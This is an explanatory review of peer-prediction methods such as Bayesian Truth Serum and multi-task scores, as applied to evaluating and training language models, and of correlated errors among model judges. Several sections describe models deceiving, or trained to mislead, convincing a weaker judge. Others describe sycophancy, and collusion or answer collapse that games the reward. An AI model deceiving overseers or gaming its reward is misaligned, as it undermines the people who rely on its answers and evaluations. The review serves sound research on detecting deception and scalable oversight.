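A designer who has a few trustworthy answers can compare reports against them. In Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown's scheme, a website sends an honest inspector to some restaurants and pays diners according to how well their reports agree with the inspector's. The inspector can make mistakes but must be unbiased.

The researchers then ask whether the website should pay for unchecked reviews using peer prediction or a flat fee. They prove that, under some mild conditions, the flat fee needs no more checks than any peer prediction method they knew of that works without a known prior.

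For example, suppose visiting a restaurant costs a diner £1 in time and effort, and the inspector's impressions are as reliable as a diner's. For each review it checks, the website pays £40 times the multi-task score, using the inspector as the other respondent. An honest diner averages £40 × 0.125 = £5, and one who reports on the tablecloths averages nothing. If the website pays a flat fee for unchecked reviews, a visit is worthwhile when it checks at least 20% of all reviews, because 20% of £5 covers the £1 cost.

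Suppose the website applies the same £40 scale to unchecked reviews but uses peer prediction, which compares diners with one another. A group that colludes by reporting tablecloths earns £20 for each unchecked review, while an honest group averages £4 per review after the cost of the visit. Peer prediction therefore rewards collusion, and honesty becomes more profitable for the group only when the website checks at least 80% of reviews.

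Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown ignore the total size of the rewards, which is reasonable for grades or points but less so for money. They had used a flat-reward system of this kind over three years in a large class where students marked each other's work, and they report that it worked well.

The harder problem for a developer is finding suitable questions to check. If trusted answers exist only for easy questions and a model can recognise those, it could answer them accurately and still give empty answers to the rest. Peer prediction is most attractive for questions that nobody can check, and spot checks help with those only if the model can't tell them apart from the checkable ones.

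### Which remedy handles which failure

The table compares the remedies using average scores from the restaurant example. These scores can be compared within a column, but not between the forecast-based column and the other two.

| What the diners do | Miller and colleagues' forecast-based score | Multi-task score | Multi-task score against an honest inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | −0.656 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
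| One diner inverts her answers and the rest are honest (her score) | −0.787 | −0.125 | −0.125 |
| Everyone says "high" | −0.410 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone inverts their answers | −0.668 | 0.125 | −0.125 |
| Everyone reports tablecloths | −0.470 | 0.5 | 0 |

Ordinary peer prediction is enough to deter a single liar in an honest group. If a group agrees on empty answers, the designer needs a multi-task rule or Jurca and Faltings's near-agreement payments to make that less profitable than honesty. A designer who knows the prior can detect a group that inverts its answers, but only trusted answers work reliably against a group that reports an irrelevant feature.

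## Using peer prediction to evaluate and train language models

Trusted answers are scarcest for the hard questions where developers most want help, and several research groups have tested how well peer prediction works without them. In these experiments, language models replace the diners, and their answers can be several paragraphs long. The experimenters therefore need a way to estimate how probable one long answer is given another, a difficulty Miller and colleagues avoided by assuming a known prior. Qiu and colleagues use a small language model to make this estimate.

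### A small model keeps the score

For each score, one model is the source, whose answer is under evaluation. Another model, the target, has answered the same question independently. A third, the expert, estimates how probable the target's answer is. The source earns

ln Pr(target's answer | source's answer) − ln Pr(target's answer).

The score is positive if the source's answer makes the target's answer easier to predict.

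The expert receives a prompt about two students, Alice and Bob. The prompt contains three earlier questions with both students' answers, then a new question with only Alice's answer. A program feeds the expert Bob's actual answer to the new question and records the probability the expert assigns to each successive token. The program then repeats this with all of Alice's answers removed. If the logarithms of these probabilities add up to −190 with Alice's answers and −210 without them, Alice earns 20 points.

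The models take turns as source and target, and each one's final score is its average as a source. Models earn nothing as targets, but they aren't told which role an answer will play, so they have no incentive to give worse answers as targets. A typical answer is 300 to 1,000 words, mostly reasoning, so the reasoning counts for much more of the score than the final answer does.

As in the puzzle of the rolling circle, a well-informed source should have an advantage over a less informed one. With a perfect expert, however, this advantage would vanish. By Bayes' rule, Alice's answer A raises the probability of Bob's answer B by the same factor as B raises the probability of A:

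Pr(B | A) / Pr(B) = Pr(A and B) / (Pr(A) × Pr(B)) = Pr(A | B) / Pr(A).

If a perfect expert compared only two models, it would always give them equal scores. A real expert can score one higher because its estimates only approximate this equality. In a larger group, a model can also score higher because its answers have more in common with the other models' answers.

### What the theorems assume

Qiu and colleagues prove that no equilibrium gives a higher reward than honesty, but the proof assumes a common prior and experts who state the probabilities that follow from it.

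Their other theorem lets priors differ if they are drawn independently from one population. It also assumes limits on how much one answer can reveal about another, and on how far two priors can disagree about the probability of the same answer. With enough participants and experts, honesty is then very likely to be an approximate equilibrium, in which nobody could gain more than a small amount by being the only one to lie. More participants and experts are needed if that amount is smaller or the priors vary more. Roughly, a lie tailored to one listener's assumptions no longer helps when the audience is large and varied. The theorem doesn't show that honesty earns higher rewards than other equilibria, and the researchers list collusion as an open problem.

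The experiments don't meet these conditions closely. A very small expert is unlikely to state the right probabilities, and the main training experiment used only one expert and four participants. Most of the models had also never trained on the scores, so they had no incentive to raise them. The theory therefore gives little support to the experimental results.

### Catching models that were told to deceive

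The researchers combined seven public question sets into one set of 37,079 questions from 85 domains, including mathematics, law and medicine. They rewrote every question to require a free-form answer and used the correct answers only to measure accuracy.

For the training experiment, the researchers first damaged Llama-3.1-8B by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then had four copies of Llama answer the questions, one of which was told to deceive, and scored the answers with SmolLM-135M, a model about one-sixtieth of Llama's size. Training the damaged model on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the higher-scoring one recovered most of its lost accuracy. Rewards from a judge model that rated each answer from 1 to 10 worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

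Three of the four copies were honest, so the score mainly had to identify the one that differed from the rest. The training removed an artificial habit of lying, but it had little effect on an ordinary Llama, and there is no sign that it made a normal model more truthful.

The researchers also tested whether the scores could distinguish honest copies of a model from copies instructed to deceive. The expert ranged from 135 million to 7 billion parameters, and the participants had 2, 8 or 27 billion. Peer prediction separated the two groups better as the participants became larger relative to the expert, and it still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the expert's size. The judge model did worse than random guessing when the deceivers were 5 to 20 times its size, presumably because their false answers were convincing.

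Qiu and colleagues explain this pattern by comparing the expert to a juror, the target to a defendant and the source to an informant. A capable juror can work out most of what the defendant will say, so the informant adds little. But an honest informant helps a weak juror a lot, and a dishonest one does serious harm, because a weak juror depends on what the informant says.

The pattern is less consistent in individual pairings. With one honest and one deceptive copy of the same model, the honest copy scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the models. The result was worst when a 3-billion-parameter Qwen expert scored a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. It was best when a 7-billion-parameter expert scored a model about a fifth of its size, where the juror explanation predicts poor performance.

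The choice of expert matters even more when the scores are used to tell right answers from wrong ones. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with correctness across individual answers from models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Parameters of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Judge model |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
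| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

The correlations are low partly because an answer is either right or wrong, while the scores vary continuously. But a developer who chose the 7-billion-parameter expert would on average have rewarded wrong answers. The researchers recommend trying several experts on a small set of tasks with known answers and keeping the best, so their method still needs some trusted answers. The developer must also assume that the best expert on those tasks will be the best on tasks nobody can check.

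The correlation between scores and accuracy also varies by subject. When the researchers averaged both within each domain, the correlation was 0.80 for mathematics and 0.82 for biology, but 0.02 for the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge. They suspect this is because models' priors differ less in scientific subjects.

A run over the whole question set with two 8-billion-parameter participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert takes 20 to 80 hours on a GPU. A judge of the same size takes 10 to 30 hours to evaluate one model.

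### When deceivers are in the majority

A score that rewards answers for predicting other answers might just favour the majority. To test this, Qiu and colleagues put one, two or three deceivers in a group of four Llama models. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, a lone deceiver scored worse than the honest models, but two or three deceivers scored better. With a 360-million-parameter expert, the honest models still scored better than two deceivers. With three deceivers, the result depended on how the researchers grouped the questions.

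They also calculated what each model would have scored if it had switched between honesty and deception while the others' answers stayed the same. With the smaller expert, honesty scored higher overall than deception at every mix of honest and deceptive models. These hypothetical scores matter for training, which responds to what a model could gain by changing its answer, whereas a developer ranking finished models sees only the actual scores.

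The deceivers in these groups had the same instructions but didn't coordinate their answers or try to raise their peer prediction scores, so they weren't colluding in the sense that Jurca and Faltings studied. Models that could agree on an irrelevant feature, such as the tablecloths in the restaurant example, would be a harder test.

In most of the experiments, the researchers had also asked for the deception, using one prompt to request false but extremely convincing answers and another to remove any caveats that revealed they were false. One test instead used MisleadLM, which had learned to mislead people through training on human feedback. Smaller experts again did better at distinguishing it from honest models. This test is more realistic, but MisleadLM had learned to fool human raters, and a model trained against peer prediction might learn other ways to deceive.

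### Bayesian Truth Serum inside one model

Mytsyk and colleagues need only one model. They ask it the same true/false question 64 times and treat the responses as the group. Each prompt includes an opinion from the user. In each response, the model answers the question and predicts what percentage of people would say "true", which the researchers use as a stand-in for a prediction about the other 63 responses. Each response's reward is its BTS score, and training makes responses that score above the group's average more likely.

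When a model is unsure, copies of it can follow different lines of reasoning to different conclusions. The researchers treat each conclusion as a private signal drawn from the model's overall belief. The copies have a common prior because they are the same model reading the same prompt. A copy that gives in to the user instead of reporting its own conclusion is like a diner who reports "high" after a poor meal.

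The researchers prove that, in a large enough group, a response that gives in earns less on average than an honest one, even if other responses give in too. They can't establish that 64 responses are enough, and they don't prove that training on the reward reduces sycophancy. The reward also can't distinguish an honest group from one that always states the opposite of what it believes. The researchers argue that training is unlikely to produce such a group, because the model starts close to honesty and would score worse at every step on the way to always stating the opposite.

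The researchers trained SmolLM3-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 800 questions and tested it on another 100. When the prompt included the user's opinion, the model changed its answer on 23% of the test questions before training and 4% after. Accuracy with the opinion included rose from 80% to 93%, while accuracy without it fell by 2 points. Each percentage point is about one question, and they ran the training only once.

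Four other models of similar size gave weaker results on the same test. The share of changed answers fell by 9 points for Phi-3-mini, but rose by 1 point for Llama-3.2-3B, 2 for Qwen3-4B and 3 for Gemma-3-4B. Qwen3-4B had little room to improve because it started at 10%.

The Phi-3 result also required human intervention. Later in training, the model began to give the same answer with or without the user's opinion. The automatic procedure selected a version from this later stage because it never changed its answer. The researchers replaced it with an earlier version after checking accuracy against the correct answers, which the method is meant to work without.

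Gains were more consistent in longer conversations. In separate training and tests based on SYCON-Bench, all five models held their position longer under repeated objections, by 0.18 to 1.04 rounds out of five, and three of these improvements were statistically significant. But in two of the three kinds of conversation, a model could score well by never varying its answer.

### Which part of the reward does the work

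Mytsyk and colleagues retrained SmolLM3-3B with parts of the BTS score and with other rewards. The table shows changes in percentage points on the true/false test.

| Reward | Answers changed under pressure | Accuracy under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Full BTS score | −19.0 | +13.0 |
| Information score only | +24.5 | −29.0 |
| Prediction score only | −13.6 | +11.0 |
| Correct answers | −18.0 | +17.0 |
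| Peer Truth Serum | −15.0 | +14.0 |
| Robust BTS | +11.3 | −13.0 |
| Randomised Robust BTS | +0.2 | −5.0 |

Bayesian Truth Serum (BTS) reduced sycophancy about as much as a reward for correct answers did, even though BTS doesn't use correct answers. Without the prediction score, training made the model converge on a single answer.

This failure follows from the scoring. Suppose 90% of responses say "true", but all of them predict that only 60% will. "True" earns ln(0.9 / 0.6) = 0.41, and "false" earns ln(0.1 / 0.4) = −1.39. Training therefore makes "true" even more common, and nothing corrects the poor predictions. Once every response gives the same answer and the same prediction, they all earn the same score and training no longer changes anything. The prediction score normally prevents this by penalising the 60% estimate. Even with the full score, in theory, sycophancy may rise briefly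 until the predictions become accurate. Four of the five runs that used parts of BTS showed such a rise, though each could have been noise.

The success of the prediction score alone is harder to explain, because that score doesn't depend on the response's own answer. The researchers suggest that the prompt's statement that surprisingly common answers will earn a reward may have an effect by itself. Responses with the majority answer may also tend to contain better predictions, so rewarding predictions would indirectly reward that answer. The researchers tested neither explanation.

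The Robust BTS results also fit the theory poorly. Robust BTS makes honesty an equilibrium in any group of at least three, while ordinary BTS needs a large group, yet both robust versions failed. Peer Truth Serum worked, although it has the weakest guarantee of the rules tested.

The researchers conjecture that a reward must be higher for rarer answers. BTS and Peer Truth Serum meet this condition, whereas Robust BTS rewards a response for matching a peer, even when the whole group is shifting towards the user's opinion. But Robust BTS bases each score on only two other responses, so its rewards may instead have been too noisy. Either way, the experiments give little reason to think that a reward with a stronger equilibrium guarantee is better for training.

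Supervised training was simpler than BTS and somewhat more effective. Training on the same 800 questions with their correct answers, both with and without a user's opinion, reduced the rate of changed answers to 1% and raised accuracy under pressure by 22 points. BTS used roughly eighty times as much computation because the model writes 64 responses to each question. The extra computation might be worthwhile where correct answers are unavailable, but these experiments used questions whose answers were known.

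### Paying several models for their verdicts

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which one model answers questions and three others judge whether each answer is correct. The judges' rewards depend on each other's verdicts. Over ten rounds, the method adjusts the probabilities of the models' answers and verdicts without retraining them.

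The scoring rule, examined in *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism*, splits a batch of answers into two halves. For each half, it counts how many times two judges both said "correct" (*a*), both said "incorrect" (*d*), and disagreed in each direction (*b* and *c*). The half's score is *ad* − *bc*, and the final score is the product of the two halves' scores.

Suppose each half contains four answers, and two honest judges agree that two are correct and two are incorrect. Each half scores 2 × 2 − 0 × 0 = 4, and the reward is their product, 16. If one judge always says "correct", each half scores 0, so the reward is 0. But if one judge inverts every verdict, each half scores −4 and the reward is still 16. The method avoids inverted verdicts by starting with models whose verdicts are roughly honest and limiting how much training can change them.

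The judges' majority vote reached 70.7% accuracy on MMLU, compared with 60.0% for the best rival method. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, it reached 87.0%, compared with 78.0%. The gain over the best single judge was smaller, since that judge had already scored 62.7% on MMLU and 82.9% on ARC-Challenge alone. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the vote reached only 22.5%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

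The guarantee assumes the judges' errors are independent given the correct answer. Chen and colleagues justify this by saying the models run separately, but models that learned from similar text can make the same mistake without communicating. In one of their examples, most judges accepted a mouse running from a coyote as an example of learned behaviour, both before and after the game.

### Learning from a group's final answer

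The same kind of score can control how strongly a model learns from its own answers. In *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three small models answer maths problems in turn, each reading the earlier answers. The method uses the last answer as the reference and scores each of the other models by how much its answer raises the probability of that reference. A low score leads to a larger training update.

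Average accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.3 points on three maths tests. The method also did better than training on the majority answer in all nine combinations of model and test. The models trained on the test questions, though without the answers, so the gains may not carry over to new questions.

It is unclear why the method works. Feng and colleagues say the larger updates correct answers that don't fit the group's conclusion. But under their formula, each update makes a model more likely to repeat its own answer, and the update is largest when that answer fits worst. A model trains on the final answer only if it answered last. The improvement may come more from reading other models' answers than from the peer prediction score.

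### Labels that predict one another

A single model can also act as its own peer group. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a base model label a set of claims as true or false, without giving it any correct labels. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, searches for labels with a high total score:

a × Σ ln Pr(label of one claim | that claim and all the other labelled claims) − number of contradictions.

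The constant a balances the two parts. The first part is high when the model can predict each label from the rest. Labelling everything "true" would score well on the first part alone, as "always high" did for the diners, so the second part penalises contradictions, such as accepting two different answers to the same sum. The search starts with about eight random labels and adds or revises one at a time, usually keeping a change only if it raises the score.

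On a maths test and a test of common misconceptions, training on these labels worked as well as training on correct ones. The method guessed whether a man or a woman had written a blog post with 80% accuracy, compared with 60% for human annotators. The researchers also used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, that assistant scored about as well as one trained on human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding.

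The method finds a pattern that is already natural to the model, which may not be the one the developer wants. When the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than chance, because nothing in the task indicated that preference.

A more worrying failure occurs when another pattern is more prominent than the truth. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested several methods of this kind, including a substitute for Internal Coherence Maximization that needs less compute. In one experiment, they gave a model a right and a wrong solution to a maths problem and added that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. This made the methods worse at picking the right solution. When the task was to judge whether statements by politicians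 and commentators were factually correct, most methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead.

This is a realistic example of the tablecloth problem. Political leaning gives a consistent set of labels that predict each other well, so a score based on predictability does not inherently favor factual accuracy. Canavan and colleagues also found that the methods did worse when nearly all the training examples had the same correct label, or when some questions had no objective answer. Combining several sets of predictions, or adding easy questions with known answers, helped only in some cases.

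### Honesty, accuracy and consistency

Suppose a language model believes that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. A reward for honesty should favour "Philadelphia", a reward for accuracy should favour "Harrisburg", and a reward for consistency would favour whichever answer the model keeps giving. All these projects aim for truthful or accurate models, but their experiments rarely separate honesty, accuracy and consistency.

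Qiu and colleagues told the deceivers in their tests to say false things, so the honest answers were usually also accurate. When Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters answered the same questions without instructions to deceive, the larger ones generally scored higher, so a low score could mean that a model is lying or that it knows less than the others.

Mytsyk and colleagues acknowledge that their reward would preserve a false belief, since it aims at honesty. Yet their main measure, how often answers change, tracks consistency rather than honesty. The collapsed version of Phi-3 scored perfectly on it by ignoring both the user and the question. Accuracy under pressure is a useful second check, but measuring it requires knowing the correct answers.

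In the Peer Elicitation Games, one judge may have become less honest as it became more accurate. Its accuracy on ARC-Challenge rose from 57% to 86%, almost the same as that of the other two judges. If its first verdicts were honest, the game rewarded it for replacing its own judgement with its peers'. That is good for a developer who wants correct answers, but it would mislead one who wants to know what that particular model believes.

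The methods that train models on their own labels most clearly optimize for consistency. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) argues that Internal Coherence Maximization, repeated self-labelling and debate between models can all be understood as increasing coherence, the joint probability that the original model assigns to its answers. Increasing coherence improves accuracy when the truth is the simplest explanation of the model's answers taken together, but a widespread misconception or a political outlook can also be coherent.

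A cleaner test of honesty would use questions on which a model has a stable false belief. Researchers could identify these beliefs as Ren and colleagues did, by asking the model the same questions repeatedly without pressure. They could then give the model a reason to answer differently and see whether the peer prediction reward leads it to return to its original answer, switch to the correct one or say whatever the other models say.

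## When models share the same errors

A vote among models, or a reward for matching them, can identify the truth only if the models don't all make the same mistakes. Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be correct, and each of five respondents is right 80% of the time, whether they work independently or all copy the same source.

| | Five independent respondents | Five who copy one source |
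|---|---|---|
| Chance that the majority is right | 94% | 80% |
| Chance that all five are wrong | 0.03% | 20% |
| Chance that "yes" is right if all five say it | 99.9% | 80% |

Five matching answers look the same in both cases, so a developer needs to know where they came from. Even when respondents are independent, the majority can be wrong on a misleading question. If each respondent is right only 40% of the time, a majority of five is right 32% of the time, and adding more respondents lowers that rate further.

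### How alike the mistakes are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. On a leaderboard of 71 models answering four-option questions, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if models chose at random among the wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, and so did accurate models from different companies. A Google model and a model from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed.

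Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong options would tempt anyone. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) compares models with human readers, though it measures agreement rather than error. On the same documents, agreement beyond chance was 0.040 between two human readers and 0.203 between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.4 agreed with itself at 0.248 when the researchers reworded the prompt, so asking Claude Opus 5 as well was not very different from asking GPT-5.4 twice.

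Accurate models agree often just because they are often right. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance),

where the chance figure depends on the two models' accuracy. They sorted 130 models into groups of similar accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. The mistakes were more alike in the more accurate groups. Harder questions produced only slightly more similar mistakes, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. Faulty answer keys might contribute, since they account for a growing share of a model's recorded errors as its real errors disappear.

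Shared mistakes also mislead a model that grades other models. In Goel and colleagues' experiment, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, getting 51% right compared with 41% for Qwen2.5-7B.

The formula for circles of friends also applies to panels of models that judge answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine judges, which makes them equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Adding judges of the same kind could never raise that number above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

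In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges provided as much evidence as 3.51 independent ones, and changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors. Shared errors can also mislead an experimenter. In 28% of samples of 100 comparisons, counting every judge's vote as a separate observation gave a statistically significant result when counting each comparison once did not.

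### Asking more often

Language models often do better on maths and programming when a developer collects many answers and a program checks which ones work. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested whether collecting many answers also helps when nothing can check them. They asked five open-weight models, with 4 to 235 billion parameters, yes/no or true/false questions and collected 25 answers per question from each. They used 100 questions each on general facts (BoolQ), common sense (Com2Sense) and events after the models' training, and 35 from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test.

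They combined the answers in five ways: a majority vote, the single most confident answer, votes weighted by confidence, votes weighted by predicted popularity, and the surprisingly popular rule. No method consistently beat a single answer, and on the forecasting questions every method did about as well as a coin toss. On BoolQ, majority voting raised one model's accuracy from 74% to 80% and changed the other four models' accuracy by about 2 points or less. With only 100 questions, the confidence intervals were 15 to 20 points wide, so the experiment rules out large, dependable gains but could easily have missed a gain of one point.

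The Com2Sense results deserve less weight. For three models, the majority vote was about 24 points less accurate than the average single answer. A gap that large would require the answers to split almost evenly in many cases, but the most common answer changed in only 1.5% of cases when the researchers altered the sampling temperature. The two figures may come from different sets of answers.

Two models that both get a yes/no question wrong must give the same answer, so problems with open answers are a better test of whether models share errors. On the MATH benchmark, when several models missed a question, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. A common slip, such as forgetting a factor of two, could cause this without any copying, but it would still mislead a vote among the models.

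In a control experiment, the researchers showed models 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. There was no right answer, but some pairs of models agreed more than chance predicts, with a correlation of up to 0.35. The researchers attribute this to biases that the models share, beyond any shared knowledge. Some of the agreement might arise simply because several models picked a letter they had seen in the string. If the characters came evenly from the 94 printable ones, about three-quarters of the strings would contain a capital A, B, C or D.

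The models also predicted what percentage of language models would say "yes". Their predictions correlated strongly with the actual votes, while their stated confidence correlated only weakly with accuracy. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues conclude that models predict what other models will say better than they identify the truth. A model can predict well without any special knowledge of other models. If it expects them all to answer as it does, its prediction mostly repeats its own vote, and it will usually be right when most models agree. But the surprisingly popular rule needs a minority that knows the answer and expects the majority to get it wrong.

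### A reversed rule on Humanity's Last Exam

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues reversed the surprisingly popular rule on Humanity's Last Exam, choosing the answer that was less popular than predicted. This picked the right answer 80% of the time. They present the result as a diagnostic and don't recommend using the reversed rule.

The way the exam's questions were chosen probably explains the result. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) report in *Humanity's Last Exam* that they tested each proposed question on leading models and rejected it if the models could answer it. A question with a short exact answer could pass only if every model they tried got it wrong. If the answer was "yes" or "no", all those models must have given the same wrong answer. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues used yes-or-no questions of this kind, so any rule that tends to oppose the models will do well.

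Reversing a plain majority vote would have worked about as well. The five models' separate majority votes were right on 9% to 29% of these questions, so the opposite answers would have been right on 71% to 91%. On BoolQ, where nobody selected the questions this way, the surprisingly popular rule was right on 60% to 82% of questions for individual models, so reversing it would have been right on only 18% to 40%.

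The sample also has only 35 questions, so the 80% result (28 questions) has a 95% interval of roughly 64% to 90%. An appendix to the paper says that the ordinary rule produced large gains on this exam, but in the paper's results its accuracy was between 8% and 29%.

The low scores may still be evidence of shared errors, since other models had already failed the questions and these five missed most of them. But some of the errors may be in the answer key. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 closely reviewed physics questions from the exam had a reference answer that was incorrect or physically impossible. Selecting questions that models get wrong tends to keep such questions in, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong.

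### Less accurate but better calibrated

Bayesian Truth Serum (BTS) scores can also weight a panel's votes. Liu's 2026 workshop paper, *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, tested this with four models judging 871 code review items. Every version of the weighting was about one percentage point less accurate than a majority vote, and so was the surprisingly popular rule. A smaller test on 150 general questions showed the same pattern.

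One point is only about nine items, but the differences were statistically significant. The reported p-values are exactly what a standard paired test gives if the alternative rules overruled the majority on only six to nine items and were wrong every time.

The BTS scores did improve calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. If a panel is 90% confident in a group of answers and 75% of them are right, its calibration error is 15 points. The BTS versions reduced calibration error by 21% to 32%, which would lower 15 points to between 10 and 12. Liu explains that the scores pull extreme confidence towards the middle, which slightly reduces accuracy but improves calibration when a panel is overconfident. Lowering the majority vote's confidence might achieve the same improvement, so the result doesn't show that the models' predictions about one another contained useful information.

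Liu says the theory fits the models badly because they learned largely from the same text, they don't try to maximise a score, and their stated confidence is sampled text that need not reflect consistent probabilities.

### Where the idea has worked

An earlier experiment was more encouraging. Naman Goel (2023), in *On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models*, treated the passages in a single model's training text as the crowd. Each candidate answer scores

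probability of the answer after the question / probability of the answer after a bare question mark.

A model asked which Dutch city houses the government may favour Amsterdam because people write about it often. Dividing by the second probability removes that advantage and can favour the right answer, The Hague.

On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions, the ratio raised the accuracy of LLaMA-2 7B from 34% to 58%. Much of that gain may come from correcting for answer length, since a long answer has a lower total probability than a short one. Averaging the probability over the words brought the same model to 54%. For GPT-2 XL, averaging didn't help, but the ratio still raised accuracy from 36% to 52%.

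TruthfulQA contains only questions written in the expectation that models would fail, including 437 that were kept because a model had answered them wrongly. This selection favours any rule that departs from the most probable answer, as on Humanity's Last Exam. Goel therefore also tried two ordinary tests. The ratio raised accuracy at choosing story endings by 5 to 9 points for most models, but made little difference on questions about cause and effect. On TruthfulQA's questions about logical falsehoods, such as whether all real numbers are real numbers, the ratio lowered LLaMA-2 7B's accuracy from 86% to 29%.

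Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, tested the rule on groups of newer models. They used answers to thousands of questions to calculate how often one model gives a certain answer when another gives the same or a different one. This replaces asking the models for predictions and requires no answer key.

Ai and colleagues' theory favours majority voting over the surprisingly popular rule when models err independently. Suppose two models are always right and two guess. If both guessers are wrong, the vote is split two against two. The surprisingly popular rule then chooses the guessers' answer, because the reliable models always agree, so their agreement is never surprising. Ai and colleagues propose an alternative, Inverse Surprising Popularity, which compares the votes for an answer with the support expected for it if the other models had answered differently. A reliable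 model would never have given its answer if the other reliable model had disagreed, so their agreement now counts in the answer's favour. Both rules choose the right answer when all four models agree on it, so the new rule doesn't simply reverse the old one.

They also tried a weighted vote, which uses the same statistics to estimate each model's accuracy. The table shows each method's accuracy, in per cent, with the four stronger models.

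| Test | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular | Inverse version | Weighted vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better of two replies | 72.2 | 72.3 | 73.3 | 73.7 | 73.1 |
| MMLU exam questions | 89.3 | 88.3 | 90.0 | 90.4 | 91.0 |
| Predicting whether mothers will listen to a health message | 85.2 | 84.6 | 85.8 | 85.8 | 85.3 |

The surprisingly popular rule beat majority voting in 15 of 16 model combinations on the first test, in none on MMLU and in four on the health messages. The two new methods produced small but consistent gains. These gains don't contradict Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, who didn't test these methods and used too few questions to detect gains of this size.

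Estimating accuracy from agreement can be misleading because models can agree often by making the same mistakes. The new methods still beat majority voting when Ai and colleagues combined models from the same families. But on the 13,886 MMLU questions where at least two of the four stronger models chose the same wrong option, the weighted vote was right only 24.8% of the time, compared with 17.2% for majority voting and 25% for guessing.

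*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a 2026 benchmark, describes a similar limit. When models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but their majority vote was right on 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

Mixing models can help more with numerical estimates than with yes/no questions, because overestimates and underestimates can cancel out, while all wrong answers to a yes/no question are the same. In *Wisdom of the Machines*, Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues (2026) had three models estimate weights and prices from photographs. The median of the three models' answers beat 68% of individual guesses on average, while sampling one model repeatedly at higher temperatures gave no significant benefit. In one example, two models underestimated a person's weight and the third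 overestimated it.

### Whether models show false consensus

BTS works only if respondents who give different answers also predict others' answers differently, as the false consensus effect implies they will. Choi and colleagues found that effect in language models, but their results also show why it may be a weak basis for BTS.

Choi and colleagues first let each of four models choose freely while playing 40 different students. In 12 of the 16 combinations of model and story, all 40 "students" chose the same option, so the researchers had to assign each model its choice. If all copies of a model give the same answer, there is no minority whose predictions could differ. Different models sometimes chose differently, so a mixed group is more promising.

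The effect was also smaller and less stable than in people, whose estimates differed by 17 to 22 points in all four stories. In a story about a supermarket, Claude 3's estimates differed by 25.5 points in the expected direction. When the researchers gave it reasons for the opposite choice, they differed by 29.5 points in the other direction. Making Claude 3 reason and then reconsider nearly eliminated the effect in the same story, but doing so with GPT-4 increased it from 8 to 24.5 points. A BTS score could therefore depend heavily on how the developer words the prompt.

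These estimates concerned the general public. For a panel of models, the relevant test would be to ask them about other models and compare the predictions of those that voted "yes" with those of the models that voted "no".

### What would restore independence

Sampling one model repeatedly doesn't give independent evidence. In Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' experiment, changing the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 changed a model's most common answer in only 2.9% of cases. Using models from several companies helps somewhat, but their errors still overlap a lot. Goel and colleagues' preliminary evidence suggests that using a different architecture may not add much diversity.

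Denisov-Blanch and colleagues expect that models trained on separate data or for different objectives would do better. This addresses the cause of shared errors directly, but it is expensive, and dividing up the text would leave each model with less to learn from. They also suggest giving models access to documents, tools or human feedback, or training a separate checker on answers that people have labelled. These add new information without making the models more independent. If five models all look up the same web page, their answers still depend on one source. It would be better for one to read the case records, another to run a calculation and a third to consult a specialist.

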